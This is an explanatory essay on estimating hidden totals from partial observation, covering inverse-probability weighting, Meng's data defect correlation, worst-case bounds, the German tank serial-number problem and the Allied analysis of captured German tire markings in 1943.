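# Estimating undisclosed totals from partial observation, from wartime serial numbers to AI compute

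## Estimating a total that is not disclosed

Estimating an undisclosed total means working out how much of something exists when its holder will not publish the figure and an outsider can see only part of it. The outsider counts the visible part, makes assumptions about how it became visible, and extrapolates to the rest. Allied analysts did this for German tires, tanks and rockets during the Second World War, and researchers now do it for the computing power that AI developers use but do not report. War deaths, smuggled goods and military stockpiles raise the same problem.

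Most of the tools come from survey sampling, which uses some members of a population to learn about the whole. A survey statistician normally decides which members can be sampled and with what probability. An analyst working from captured equipment, leaked documents or satellite photographs has to use whatever is available, and the holder may have influenced what that is.

A *unit* is one of the things that make up the total, such as a tank, a death, a chip or a training run. The *total* is the sum of the sizes of all units, observed or not. In a simple count, every unit has size one. A unit's *inclusion probability* is the chance that it is observed. An *estimate* is a best guess at the total, given a model of how units came to be observed, and it can be wrong by chance even when the model is right. A *bound* is a value that the total cannot pass if the stated assumptions hold.

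An invented example shows how these fit together. Suppose a country has 100 factories, or "sites". Eighty small sites produce 10 units each and twenty large ones produce 50 each, so the total is 1,800. An observer has a 0.25 chance of seeing each small site and a 0.05 chance of seeing each large one, perhaps because the owner guards the large ones better. On average, the observer would see 20 small sites and 1 large one, with a combined output of 250.

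If the observer with that typical haul also knows that there are 100 sites, the natural first step is to average the 21 outputs, which gives 11.9, and multiply by 100. The resulting estimate of about 1,190 is a third too low.

### Weighting by the chance of being observed

The standard remedy for unequal chances goes back to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. (The same issue of the journal carried an article on serial number analysis, the method behind the wartime estimates.) Their estimator divides each observed value by its inclusion probability and adds up the results:

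estimated total = Σ yₖ / πₖ, summed over the observed units k

Here yₖ is the size of unit k and πₖ is its inclusion probability. A site with a one-in-four chance of discovery stands for four sites, itself and three that the observer missed, while a site with a one-in-twenty chance stands for twenty. *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (2020) explains that the weighting inflates the values of units with a low inclusion probability and deflates the values of those with a high one.

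In the example, the small sites contribute 20 × 10 / 0.25 = 800 and the single large site contributes 50 / 0.05 = 1,000, which add up to the true total of 1,800. The same weights also give the number of sites, 20 / 0.25 + 1 / 0.05 = 100, so the observer did not need to know it in advance. If every unit has the same chance of inclusion, the method reduces to the ordinary sample average, as *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) shows.

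The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the same process equals the true total. The observer sees a unit of size y with probability π. The unit contributes y/π to the estimate if it is seen and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is y.

But an observer has only one sample, and the estimate from it can be far off. If the twenty large sites are discovered independently, there is a 36% chance that the observer sees none of them, and the estimate is then about 800. If the observer sees two large sites instead of one, the estimate rises to about 2,800. The standard deviation of the estimate is roughly 990, more than half the total. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) identifies the estimator's main drawback as its variance, which may be very large when some inclusion probabilities are very small.

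A worse difficulty for an outsider is that the formula requires the true probabilities of discovery. From the same 21 sites, an observer who thinks that large sites have a 0.10 chance of discovery would estimate a total of 1,300, and one who thinks the chance is 0.025 would estimate 2,800. Survey designers set these probabilities in advance, so they can use samples that overrepresent some groups. Wu (2022), in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, traces the main problem with volunteer and convenience samples to the unknown process by which people entered them, and adds that correcting the resulting bias requires information about the population from outside the sample. For web surveys, Wu prefers to get this information from a second, properly drawn survey that recorded the same background variables, but a comparable source seldom exists for a hidden total.

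### Where the error of a plain average comes from

How wrong does the unweighted average go, and what determines it? Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact answer:

observed average − true average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the number of units, n the number observed, and σ the standard deviation of size across all N units. ρ is the correlation across all N units between a unit's size and an indicator R, which equals 1 if the observer saw the unit and 0 if not. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation.

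The derivation starts with the observed average, which equals the population average of R × y divided by n/N, the average of R. Subtracting the true average of y leaves the covariance of R and y divided by n/N. That covariance equals the correlation between R and y times their standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation depends only on n/N, and dividing it by n/N gives the square root.

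For the hundred sites, σ is 16 and √(79/21) is 1.94. The observed average is 11.9 and the true average is 18, an error of −6.1 per site. A correlation of −0.196 between output and being observed accounts for the whole error, since −0.196 × 1.94 × 16 = −6.1. Across a hundred sites, the estimated total is 1,190 instead of 1,800, about 610 too low.

The identity does not involve probability, so it holds even if each site is permanently visible or permanently hidden. It requires only that the recorded values are accurate.

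Meng also translates the error into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. By that measure, the 21 sites are equivalent to a random sample of six or seven. His own example uses a large 2016 election study, in which he found a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting that intention. He calculates that even this small correlation would have made answers from about 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

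Observing more sites does not correct the error, and it makes the wrong estimate look more precise, or as Meng puts it, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If the invented country had 10,000 sites, in the same proportions and with the same chances of discovery, the observer would see 2,100 of them and the scaled-up average would still be a third too low. But a textbook 95% interval around the estimate would be a tenth as wide. Per hundred sites, it would run from about 1,150 to 1,230, compared with roughly 820 to 1,560 before, while the true figure is 1,800 in both cases.

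Nobody can compute ρ from the sample alone, because every unit in the sample has R = 1. The calculation also requires the true average. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) solved for ρ in Covid-19 surveys by using benchmark figures as the true averages. For an undisclosed total, a benchmark may not become available until archives open decades later, if it ever does.

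Meng suggests that the state-by-state correlations from the 2016 election could inform expectations for 2020. But there are reasons to be cautious about applying a correlation from one case to another. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to critics who had used the measure against two large surveys, objects that it leaves out every survey error except sampling bias. The paper also stresses that ρ can change even if the way people enter the sample does not. The hundred sites illustrate this second point. If half of them were large and both chances of discovery stayed the same, the correlation would move from −0.20 to −0.28. An analyst drawing on an old case would do better to reuse its inclusion probabilities, if there is reason to think they have not changed.

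### Three assumptions called independence

Two events are independent if knowing whether one occurred doesn't change the probability of the other. Analysts who estimate undisclosed totals often refer to independence, and they may mean the independence of any of three different pairs of events.

Independence *between units* means that seeing one unit does not change the chance of seeing another. It fails when the observer finds units in clusters. Suppose that the twenty large sites share one compound, so that the observer sees all of them (with probability 0.05) or none. Each site keeps its inclusion probability, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate still averages 1,800. But the estimate is now near 800 in nineteen cases out of twenty and near 20,800 in the other, and its standard deviation rises from about 990 to about 4,360. An analyst who assumed independence would report a margin of error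 several times too small. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) treats independence as the condition that keeps the usual variance formulas valid. Wu rates it the least crucial of his assumptions, since a failure reduces efficiency somewhat but leaves the methods valid.

Independence *between lists* means that appearing on one list does not change the chance of appearing on the other. It matters when two sources each record part of the same population, as when a hospital and a newspaper both name the dead. If the lists are independent, their overlap can be used to estimate the missing inclusion probability. Say two observers each list 20 of the 80 small sites and have 5 in common. The first observer listed a quarter of the sites on the second list, so presumably listed a quarter of all sites, and 20 / 0.25 gives 80. If instead both rely on the same informant and have 10 sites in common,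 the same calculation gives 40. Longer lists from the same informant would not remove this error.

The 1,190 arose because a unit's size was not independent of whether the observer saw it. Meng's ρ measures how far a given sample departs from this independence. Statisticians often make a weaker assumption, that size and discovery are independent among units that are alike in other known respects. Suppose large sites escape notice only because they tend to be in the remote north, and within the north the observer is as likely to find a large site as a small one. Estimating region by region then removes the bias. Wu calls this weaker assumption the most crucial of all and notes that the sample data cannot test it.

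Where even the weaker version fails, one can try to model how participation depends on the answer. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) does this with a logistic curve, using a coefficient γ that is zero when there is no such dependence. For the hundred sites, γ would be about −0.046 per unit of output. The correction requires assuming a shape for the curve, a shape for the distribution of answers among participants, and a non-zero chance of participation for everybody.

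### When the holder chooses what to show

*Strategic reporting* means disclosing, hiding or displaying units to influence what an observer concludes. A holder who wants to look weak hides the large sites, while one who wants to look strong might open all twenty of them to visitors, along with twenty small ones. Those forty sites average 30, so an observer who scales up that average estimates a total of 3,000.

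Strategic reporting can upset any of the three kinds of independence. A holder can cluster units or feed the same story to two sources, but strategic reporting mainly affects the link between size and discovery, for a reason that follows from Meng's identity. Of the three terms on the right-hand side, the square root and the standard deviation are never negative, so the sign of the error depends on ρ, the correlation between size and being seen. A holder who shows genuine units and wants the observer's average to come out too low, or too high, therefore has to create such a correlation. Bad weather over a test range may create a slight one by accident, but a holder who deliberately sorts units by size can make it as strong as concealment allows.

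Weighting offers limited protection. Suppose the observer has learned the true chances of 0.25 and 0.05, and the owner then halves the visibility of the large sites. If the observer keeps using the old figures, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate falls to 1,300 on average, and the observer cannot detect the change from the sample. Dummy units instead make the recorded values false, so the identity no longer applies.

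Some theory covers estimation from data supplied by people with a stake in the result. *The Model Selection Curse* (2018) describes this literature as small and cites, among others, work by Caragiannis and colleagues on estimating an average when the people supplying the observations want to pull it toward their own value. In *Adversarial Selection* (2026), two opposed parties draw a sample together. One strikes out some items, the other picks one, and they repeat this until the sample is full. The selected items sit at regular intervals along the ranked population, so the sample resembles the whole even though neither party wants a fair one. This method might suit an inspection that both sides have agreed to, but it requires a complete list of items, which an estimator lacks when the total is hidden.

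A fully concealed unit has an inclusion probability of zero. Repeated observation can make up for a small inclusion probability, but not for one of zero. If a large site has a 0.05 chance of being found on each look, an observer who takes a hundred independent looks at the country has a 99% chance of finding it. Now suppose that five of the twenty large sites are underground and that no method in use can detect them. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate then averages 1,550, because the five hidden sites never appear in a sample. Taking more looks reduces the estimate's spread around 1,550 but does not change that average.

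Wu distinguishes two ways units can be out of reach. Sometimes the accessible part of the population is roughly a random draw from the whole, as when a volunteer survey recruits at shopping centers and anyone might have gone shopping that week. Every unit then had some chance of being included, and the standard methods still work. In other cases, units with certain features can never appear, such as people without internet access in a web survey. For those, he writes, there is "no simple fix." Deliberate concealment belongs in the second group. Wu also reports a remark by the statistician Mary Thompson that treating inclusion as random is itself an assumption. That assumption is probably weakest where someone decides what to disclose.

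### Bounds that need no model of observation

An analyst who distrusts every available assumption about inclusion probabilities can still report a range for the total. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes an approach he began to develop in 1989, in which the analyst calculates the ends of the range by filling in the missing values first with the lowest possible numbers and then with the highest.

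The observer has seen 21 of the 100 sites, and their combined output is 250. If output cannot be negative and no site can exceed 50, the 79 unseen sites produce between 0 and 79 × 50 = 3,950, so the total lies between 250 and 4,200. This range holds however the 21 sites came to light, even if the owner chose them or some of the others had no chance of discovery. Its width, 3,950, is 79% of the 5,000 that was possible before any site was seen, which matches the share of sites unseen. Manski derives the general form of this relation, in which the share of missing data determines the width of the range.

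The upper bound comes from two facts outside the sample, the number of sites and the cap on their size. Without a limit on both, we could say only that the total is at least 250.

The range is wide, and further assumptions narrow it. In the table below each row adds to or tightens the one above.

| Assumption | Range for the total | Contains 1,800? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sites, none above 50 | 250 to 4,200 | yes |
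| No site below 10 | 1,040 to 4,200 | yes |
| Average of unseen sites within 10 of the observed average | 1,040 to 1,980 | yes |
| The same, within 5 | 1,040 to 1,590 | no |
| The two averages are equal | 1,190 | no |

The last row makes the strongest claim and gives the plain scaled-up average again. The real gap between the two averages is 7.7, so the range stops containing the true value somewhere between the third row and the fourth, and the observer cannot tell. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that the more an analyst assumes, the less credible the result is.

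The condition on the two averages comes from *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), which also discusses how large a gap to allow. A researcher who drew the sample at random can calculate beforehand how likely each size of gap is and use that to choose a limit. An outsider who isn't sure how the 21 sites came to be in the sample has to choose the limit by judgment.

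One can also put limits on the inclusion probabilities rather than on the missing values. A method by Aronow and Lee lets the unknown probabilities vary freely between two fixed limits. With limits of 0.05 and 0.25, the typical sample gives a range of about 1,040 to 1,800, with the true total at the top. Raising the lower limit to 0.10 reduces the top of the range to about 1,440. The range also depends on which sites happen to be sampled. If the sample had included no large site, both ends would have been 1,000. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on this method and narrows such ranges by assuming a shape for the distribution of sizes, for example that it is symmetric. Symmetry may be a sensible assumption for test scores, but it would be a mistake for a population with four-fifths of its units at 10 and the rest at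 50.

Statisticians have long complained that worst-case ranges are too wide to be useful. William Cochran, who had suggested a related calculation with two colleagues in 1954, played it down for that reason in 1977. Manski answers that a wide range is an honest report of what the data can support, and that analysts who insist on a single figure usually get it from assumptions they cannot defend. A larger sample of the same kind does not solve the problem. Molinari points out in the review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) that such problems improve only with a different and better type of data, such as data with fewer gaps.

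A second source with different gaps can narrow the range. If one body of evidence puts a total between 250 and 4,200 and another, say electricity records, puts it between 1,500 and 6,000, then the total lies between 1,500 and 4,200, provided that the assumptions behind both ranges hold. The narrowest range may not affect the result. In an example from Manski, three doctors' records put the same survival rate at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. The common range is 0.5 to 0.6, and it would be the same without the first doctor's records, even though they give the narrowest range. If the ranges don't overlap, at least one of the assumptions behind them is false.

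## The serial-number formula and what it assumes

In the example of the hundred invented sites, the observer had to learn the total from another source. Serial numbers can supply such a total. If a manufacturer numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, a captured tank numbered 60 shows that the manufacturer has built at least 60, even if the enemy has never seen the other 59.

In the idealized problem, the maker numbers its tanks from 1 to N without gaps. The enemy captures k tanks, with every set of k equally likely, and the largest serial number among them is m. The task is to estimate N. Statisticians call this the German tank problem after its wartime use, though Harold Jeffreys had already studied it with tramcars, according to *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025). *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023) describes Alan Turing and Andrew Gleason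 discussing a version with taxicab license numbers in a crowded Washington restaurant in 1942.

The standard treatment is a 1952 paper by the statistician Leo Goodman. *Leo A. Goodman* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, credits him with the best unbiased estimators for the problem, whether or not the first number in the series is known, and with a way to estimate their variance.

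### From the average gap to an estimate

Suppose four captured tanks carry the numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60. The largest number is too low as an estimate unless the enemy happens to have captured the very last tank, so the analyst has to add something to it. There are 18 unseen numbers below 19, 20 between 19 and 40, 1 between 40 and 42, and 17 between 42 and 60. That makes 56 unseen numbers in four gaps, or 14 per gap. If the capture was random, the gap above 60 should on average be as long as the others, which puts the total at 60 + 14 = 74. In general, the k gaps up to m contain m − k unseen numbers:

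estimated N = m + (m − k)/k = m + m/k − 1

Clark, Gonye and Miller derive the same formula from probabilities in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (2021). Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. The k captured tanks can be drawn from the N produced in C(N, k) equally likely ways. In C(m − 1, k − 1) of these, the largest number is m, because the other k − 1 tanks must come from the m − 1 lower numbers. Dividing the second count by the first gives the probability of each m, and averaging m over these probabilities gives k(N + 1)/(k + 1). For four tanks out of 74, the average largest number is 60. Replacing the average with the observed m and solving for N gives the formula.

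The estimator is therefore unbiased, and it is the only unbiased estimator that uses m alone. Caminati's lecture slides *Serial number analysis* (2023) show why. If four tanks are captured and only four exist, m is 4, so the estimate for m = 4 has to be 4. If five exist, m is 4 one time in five and 5 otherwise, so the estimates average 5 only if the estimate for m = 5 is 5.25. Each later value follows from the earlier ones in the same way.

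The three lower numbers affect the formula only by being counted in k. Given that the largest is 60, the other three are a random choice from 1 to 59, whether N is 60 or 6,000, so their values add no information about N. An analyst could still use them, for example by doubling the average of all four and subtracting one, which gives 79.5. But this method can produce a total smaller than a number already seen, as with captures of 2, 3, 5 and 60, which would give 34.

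Doubling the average is also much less precise. In *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*, France (2026) puts the standard deviation with 20 observations at 4.8% of the total for the estimator based on the maximum and 12.9% for the one based on the average. The average-based estimator would need about 150 observations to match the precision the other has with 20. *Generalizing the German Tank Problem* (2022) tried several other statistics, including the second-largest number, and the original formula did better. With the four tanks, the second-largest number gives an estimate of 69. If there are really 74 tanks, the standard deviation of this method is about 24, compared with 15 for the original formula.

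That last figure comes from the variance of the estimator:

variance = (N + 1)(N − k) / (k(k + 2))

For N = 74 and k = 4, the variance is 219 and the standard deviation is 14.8. An analyst does not know N and has to use the estimate instead. For a large N and more than a few captures, the standard deviation is close to N/k, so doubling the number of captures roughly halves the error. With an ordinary average, halving the error takes four times as many observations.

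### How large the total could be

If there were 150 tanks, the chance that four random captures would all have numbers of 60 or lower is about 2%. For 100 tanks it is about 12%. The chance is roughly (m/N)^k, and the usual upper limit is the total at which it falls to 5%:

upper limit ≈ m × 20^(1/k)

For the four tanks this gives 60 × 2.11, or about 127. Goodman's exact rule, which accounts for the fact that the enemy cannot capture the same tank twice, gives 125. The 95% means that, over many random captures, the interval from m to the upper limit contains the true total at least 95% of the time with the exact rule, and almost exactly 95% of the time with the approximate formula.

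| Tanks captured | Estimate, as a multiple of m | Upper 95% limit, as a multiple of m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 4.47 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

(The middle column leaves out the −1.) A single captured tank reveals little more than the total's order of magnitude, but with twenty the upper limit is only 16% above the largest number seen. Few methods of estimating hidden totals are this precise with so little data, and the precision depends on the tanks having been captured at random.

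### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, which assigns a weight to every possible total before anyone has captured a tank. The analyst multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed serial numbers given that total, then rescales the products to add up to one. Each rescaled product is the posterior probability of its total, given the data.

Höhle and Held (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Size of a Population*, work this out for a flat prior, in which every whole number has the same weight. The posterior is zero below m, highest at m, and falls steadily from there. Its mean is

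(k − 1)/(k − 2) × (m − 1)

which for the four tanks is 3/2 × 59 = 88.5. The median is about 74.5, or 75 if we round up to a whole number as Höhle and Held do. The posterior standard deviation is 50, and the 95% range runs from 60 to 159.

The mean of 88.5 differs from the earlier estimate of 74 because the two involve different kinds of averaging. The 74 comes from a rule whose results would average out to the true total over many different captures from the same number of tanks. The 88.5 is an average over many possible totals, given this one capture. Some of those totals are very large, and they raise the mean much more than the median.

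The flat prior is partly responsible, because it gives a total of 1,000 as much weight as a total of 100. France considers a prior proportional to 1/N. In the continuous version of the problem, where the numbers need not be whole, this prior gives a mean of 80 and a Bayesian upper limit of 127, the same limit as the earlier formula, m × 20^(1/k). So the difference between upper limits of 127 and 159 comes almost entirely from the choice of prior.

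With a single captured tank, the flat prior gives no estimate. If the tank is numbered 60, the probability of drawing it from N tanks is 1/N, so the posterior weights are 1/60, 1/61, 1/62 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so they cannot be rescaled to add up to one, and the posterior has no mean or median. An analyst can get an estimate by ruling out totals above some cap, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. The mean is about 333 with a cap of 1,000 and about 1,940 with a cap of 10,000.

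With a second tank, the weights fall off as 1/N², so their sum is finite and the median is 2(m − 1). The mean is still infinite, because computing it multiplies each weight by N, which gives the infinite sum of 1/N again. The mean becomes finite with three tanks, and the standard deviation with four. With the four tanks, a cap of 1,000 lowers the mean only from 88.5 to 88.2.

Information closer to the data matters more. If an analyst knew that the factory could not have built more than 100 tanks, the mean would fall to 73. In a larger sample, even a fairly specific prior has little effect, as Höhle and Held show with the Munster Bank, an Irish bank that collapsed in 1885. A list from 1888 gives the account numbers of 48 depositors at its Cork head office whom it still owed money, the largest being 1,812. Goodman's formula gives 1,849 accounts, with an upper limit of 1,926, and the flat prior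 gives a mean of 1,850. When Höhle and Held built a prior around an imagined former employee's estimate of about 2,000 accounts, the mean rose only to 1,852.

Other uncertainties probably matter more than the choice of prior in that case. The formula estimates how many account numbers the bank had issued, including any for accounts closed before the collapse. Similarly, tank serial numbers can be used to estimate how many tanks a factory has built, including any since destroyed. The estimate also assumes that depositors who had not collected their money after three years were a random sample, which is a guess. If they mostly held old, forgotten accounts, their account numbers would tend to be low, and the estimate would be too low.

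### A lower bound and an upper limit

The two ends of the interval from 60 to 127 rest on different assumptions. If the numbering starts at 1 and skips nothing, at least 60 tanks must exist. This holds however the tanks were captured, even if the owner chose which four to abandon.

The true total can exceed 127 even when every assumption holds. An upper limit calculated this way is too low in about one capture in twenty, and the four serial numbers cannot rule out any larger total. The limit also depends entirely on the capture having been random. If the owner chose the four tanks, the 127 is meaningless, and there could be a thousand. A true upper bound would need an outside fact, such as how much steel the factory received, just as the worst-case range for the hundred sites needed a cap on their size.

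The estimate's errors are also lopsided. Suppose there are really 74 tanks and four are captured. The highest serial number that can be captured is 74, so the estimate cannot exceed 74 × 1.25 − 1 = 91.5. The lowest possible estimate is 4, which results from capturing tanks 1 to 4. As long as the numbering is sound, an unrepresentative capture can make the estimate too high by at most about N/k, but it can make the estimate as low as k.

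### When the numbering is not what it seems

If the serial numbers start above 1, the formula counts the skipped numbers as tanks. Each skipped number adds 1 + 1/k to the estimate. With four captures (k = 4) from 74 tanks numbered from 1,001, the 1,000 skipped numbers add 1,250, so the estimate averages 1,324 instead of 74.

An analyst who knows the first number can subtract the missing ones. Otherwise the estimate has to come from the range, s, which is the largest observed number minus the smallest. There is now an unseen stretch at each end, so the analyst adds two average gaps instead of one:

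estimated N = s × (1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1

The four numbers have a range of 41, which gives an estimate of 67.3. Clark and colleagues derived this result without having found it in print, but it is in Goodman's 1952 paper. If there are 74 tanks, not knowing the first number raises the estimate's standard deviation from 15 to 24. It also reduces the minimum possible total from 60 to 42, the count of numbers from 19 to 60.

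In a second paper in 1954, Goodman tried the range formula on office furniture. He noted the serial numbers of 31 desks, bookcases and other pieces in the Division of Social Sciences at the University of Chicago. They ran from 83 to 2,787, which gives an estimate of 2,883. His secretary, Mrs. Denny, later found records showing that the true number was 2,885. The method worked, but an error of only 2 was lucky, since the standard deviation of the estimate for a sample of that size is about 129.

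Unused numbers within the series also push the estimate up. Suppose the maker reserves numbers in blocks of ten but uses only the first six of each, so the series runs from 1 to 6, then 11 to 16, and so on. The last of 74 tanks gets the number 122, and with four captures the estimate averages about 121. The largest captured number can also exceed the true total, so it is no longer a lower bound. Given enough captures, an analyst could notice the pattern. If every number were in use, the chance that 20 random captures would all end in a digit from 1 to 6 is about 1 in 27,000, but with four captures it is 13%. The wartime analysts were partly protected from this error because the tanks' gearbox numbers, which France calls the most useful, typically ran in continuous sequences.

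If several factories number their tanks separately, the estimate can be too low or too high. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) covers this case. If two plants each number their tanks from 1 to 37, an analyst who assumes a single series would estimate about 37 on average, half the true total of 74. If the second plant starts at 1,001 instead, the estimate will usually be above 1,000. An analyst who can tell which plant built each captured tank can estimate the two series separately and add the results.

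The most damaging change is to issue the numbers at random. If the maker gives each of the 74 tanks a different number drawn from 1 to 10,000, the formula estimates the size of the pool, about 10,000. The enemy can then be sure only of the four tanks it has. But consecutive numbers have an advantage that Clark and colleagues mention, which is that a mechanic can see at once which of two tanks is older. With random numbers, the maker has to look up every tank in a list. Strategic reporting can also take less effort than this, since a maker who wants to look strong can just skip a thousand numbers.

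Random serial numbers still identify individual tanks, so an analyst can estimate the total from how often the same tank is seen again. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* handles both this problem and the tank problem with the same general method. Estimating from repeats takes more data, though, because with 74 tanks it takes about 13 random sightings to expect one repeat.

### When the capture is not random

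Faults in the sampling leave the lower bound valid but can make the estimate and the upper bound badly wrong. The most common fault is probably that the newest units have not yet reached places where they could be captured. If the last 20 of the 74 tanks are still in depots or on trains, they have zero probability of inclusion in the sample, and the estimate averages 54 however many tanks the enemy captures. To correct for this, an analyst needs to know the delay and the rate of production. A two-month delay at ten tanks a month would account for the missing 20.

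A milder form of the same problem arises because older tanks have had more time to be lost in battle, so low numbers are overrepresented and the estimate is again too low. If the army instead sends its newest tanks to the front and keeps the old ones in reserve, the estimate can be too high, but it cannot exceed 91.5.

Capturing units together also makes the estimate too low. Suppose the four tanks come from a single convoy with consecutive numbers, and every such convoy was equally likely to be captured. The largest number then averages only 39, and the estimate averages 48. The 95% interval contains the true total about 55% of the time. The serial-number formula uses k to estimate the size of the gaps, but four tanks from one convoy are closer to one observation than to four. Clustering did not bias the Horvitz-Thompson estimate because its inclusion probabilities come from outside the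 sample.

A partial remedy is to count groups instead of tanks. If the enemy captures two neighboring pairs, the formula averages 62 with k = 4 and 75 with k = 2. France applies a similar remedy to sensor readings from a drone that searches for the source of an odor. He treats each concentration reading as a serial number and the concentration at the source as the unknown maximum. The drone lands only when the current reading is close enough to the upper limit, which under his settings cannot happen before the 17th reading. But a slow sensor may report the same wisp of air several times, which overstates k and makes the upper limit too low, so France spaces the readings one to two seconds apart. He reports that every test flight ended within a meter of the source, even though the formula requires uniformly distributed readings and his were not. This is some evidence that the method tolerates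 moderate violations of that assumption, at least where stopping early does little harm.

An analyst can use the lower serial numbers to check whether the capture was random, though they add no information about N when the assumptions hold. In his 1954 paper, Goodman compared them with an even spread by plotting the running count of furniture numbers against a straight line from the smallest to the largest. The greatest distance between the two was 0.16 of the sample. A random sample would show a distance at least that large more than 31% of the time, so he had no reason to reject the assumption of random capture.

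The check is weak, and with a sample of four tanks it would detect almost nothing. Stratigery's *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis*, a blog post by a self-described non-statistician, simulated a hundred samples of 31 numbers concentrated near the low end of a series that ran to 2,885. The estimates averaged about 1,530, just over half the true total, yet only 33 of the 100 samples failed the check.

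The check would miss some failures even in a very large sample. It tests whether the numbers are spread evenly over the observed range, so a sample that is missing all the newest tanks can still pass. Random serial numbers also pass, because they are evenly spread by design. Dates of manufacture would reveal random numbering, because the numbers would not rise with the date.

Dates can also help when recent units are missing. Gill and Spirling (2015), in *Estimating the Severity of the WikiLeaks U.S. Diplomatic Cables Disclosure*, treated the index numbers of more than 250,000 leaked cables like the serial numbers on captured tanks, and estimated that about 5% of all cables from the period had leaked. Three estimators, one of them Bayesian, gave very similar results, but all three assume that the leaked numbers are evenly spread over the full series, so their agreement does not test that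 assumption. Gill and Spirling therefore added a regression that also uses the cables' dates. If the numbers rise steadily over time, an analyst can extend the line to the end of the year even when no late cable has leaked, assuming the embassy kept writing at the same pace.

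## German tires, tanks and rockets, 1943 to 1945

Early in 1943, a small group of American analysts in London began using the markings on captured German equipment to estimate Germany's output of it. They worked for the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy, whose staff came on loan from the State Department, the Foreign Economic Administration and the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the group's work and compares its estimates with the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry, which became available after the war.

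The idea was a little older than the program. Guglielmo (2008), in *The Contribution of Economists to Military Intelligence During World War II*, lists an OSS study called "Captured German Tires" from December 1942. (Another study from the same branch estimated German army casualties from the published obituaries of officers.)

The Allies had other ways of estimating German production, but they worked badly. Some analysts extrapolated from prewar output, using British or American experience as a guide. Others estimated the number of German divisions and multiplied by standard equipment allowances. For individual plants, analysts had agents' reports and interrogations, which contradicted each other so much that an analyst could find support for any output figure. According to Ruggles and Brodie, people fell back on whatever seemed reasonable to them.

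German equipment carried many markings, including makers' names, dates, serial numbers, and mold and casting numbers. The army needed these to trace faulty parts to their source and to order the right spares.

### Tires and their date codes

British experts had already collected markings from about 2,000 tires from aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps in North Africa. Each tire had a maker's name, a serial number and a two-letter date code. The British had used the markings mainly to identify the makers and lacked the staff to go further, so they let the Americans work with the data.

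One letter of the code, which had twelve variants, stood for the month, and the other stood for the year. If a maker numbered its tires in one rising series, sorting them by serial number put the month letters in order. Other makers had based their codes on words. Dunlop spelled "Dunlop Arbeit" backwards, from T for January to D for December. Phoenix used FONIXHAMBURG, and Semperit used the letters A to L. The codes let dealers, but not customers, see how old a tire was, and had nothing to do with wartime secrecy.

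The code used by Continental, the largest maker, was harder to read, and a wrong reading could have distorted the count. Its twelve month letters could be rearranged to spell Braunschweig, a German city. If the months followed that spelling, forwards or backwards, the serial numbers fell into scattered monthly bands. Sorting the tires by serial number instead gave a single continuous series, but it put the month letters in a scrambled order. That order seemed unlikely, since nobody could have read such a code without a code book.

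The analysts resolved this only when they had more tires. If Continental had left gaps between its monthly bands, the jumps from one month's numbers to the next would have varied more than the jumps within a month. The jumps between months did not vary more, so the series was continuous and the company really had used an anagram.

To decode the year letters, the analysts looked for tires whose age they knew from other evidence, such as those in new aircraft sizes or those still on a vehicle of known date. They also found a sharp drop in output in some makers' numbers for 1939, when those makers converted to military production.

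Ruggles and Brodie do not print the calculation of monthly output from dated serial numbers, but it can be quite simple. Suppose a maker numbered its tires in one unbroken series. The highest captured number with a January date is 40,200, and the lowest with a February date is 40,900. February's highest is 58,600, and March's lowest is 59,500. The maker must then have produced at least 17,701 tires in February (numbers 40,900 to 58,600) and at most 19,299 (40,201 to 59,499). These bounds hold however the tires reached Allied hands, provided that the maker skipped no numbers and the analysts read the dates correctly. An analyst would need the serial-number formula only to estimate how far the series runs beyond the newest captured tire.

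Five makers produced over 70% of German tires, and the sample had about 1,400 tires from them, or roughly five per maker per month. That was enough to estimate their output for nearly every month from 1939 to mid-1943. For two more makers, with 10% of output, the analysts could make estimates for only scattered months. The remaining four makers had too few tires in the sample, so the analysts estimated their output from their share of the sample.

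This last step works only if each maker's tires were equally likely to be captured, and in the raw sample they were not. Aircraft tires made up about 15% of production but almost 60% of the sample, because so many came from crashed aircraft. An aircraft tire was between eight and nine times as likely as any other tire to be in the sample. Only three companies made aircraft tires, so a simple count would have greatly exaggerated their importance.

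The analysts separated aircraft tires from the rest. Within each group, the large makers' shares of the sample matched their shares of output as estimated from serial numbers. Because the serial numbers provided a second measure of output, the analysts could test whether a tire's chance of capture depended on its maker, which is rarely possible. They could run the test only on the large makers, though, and had to assume that the result held for the small ones.

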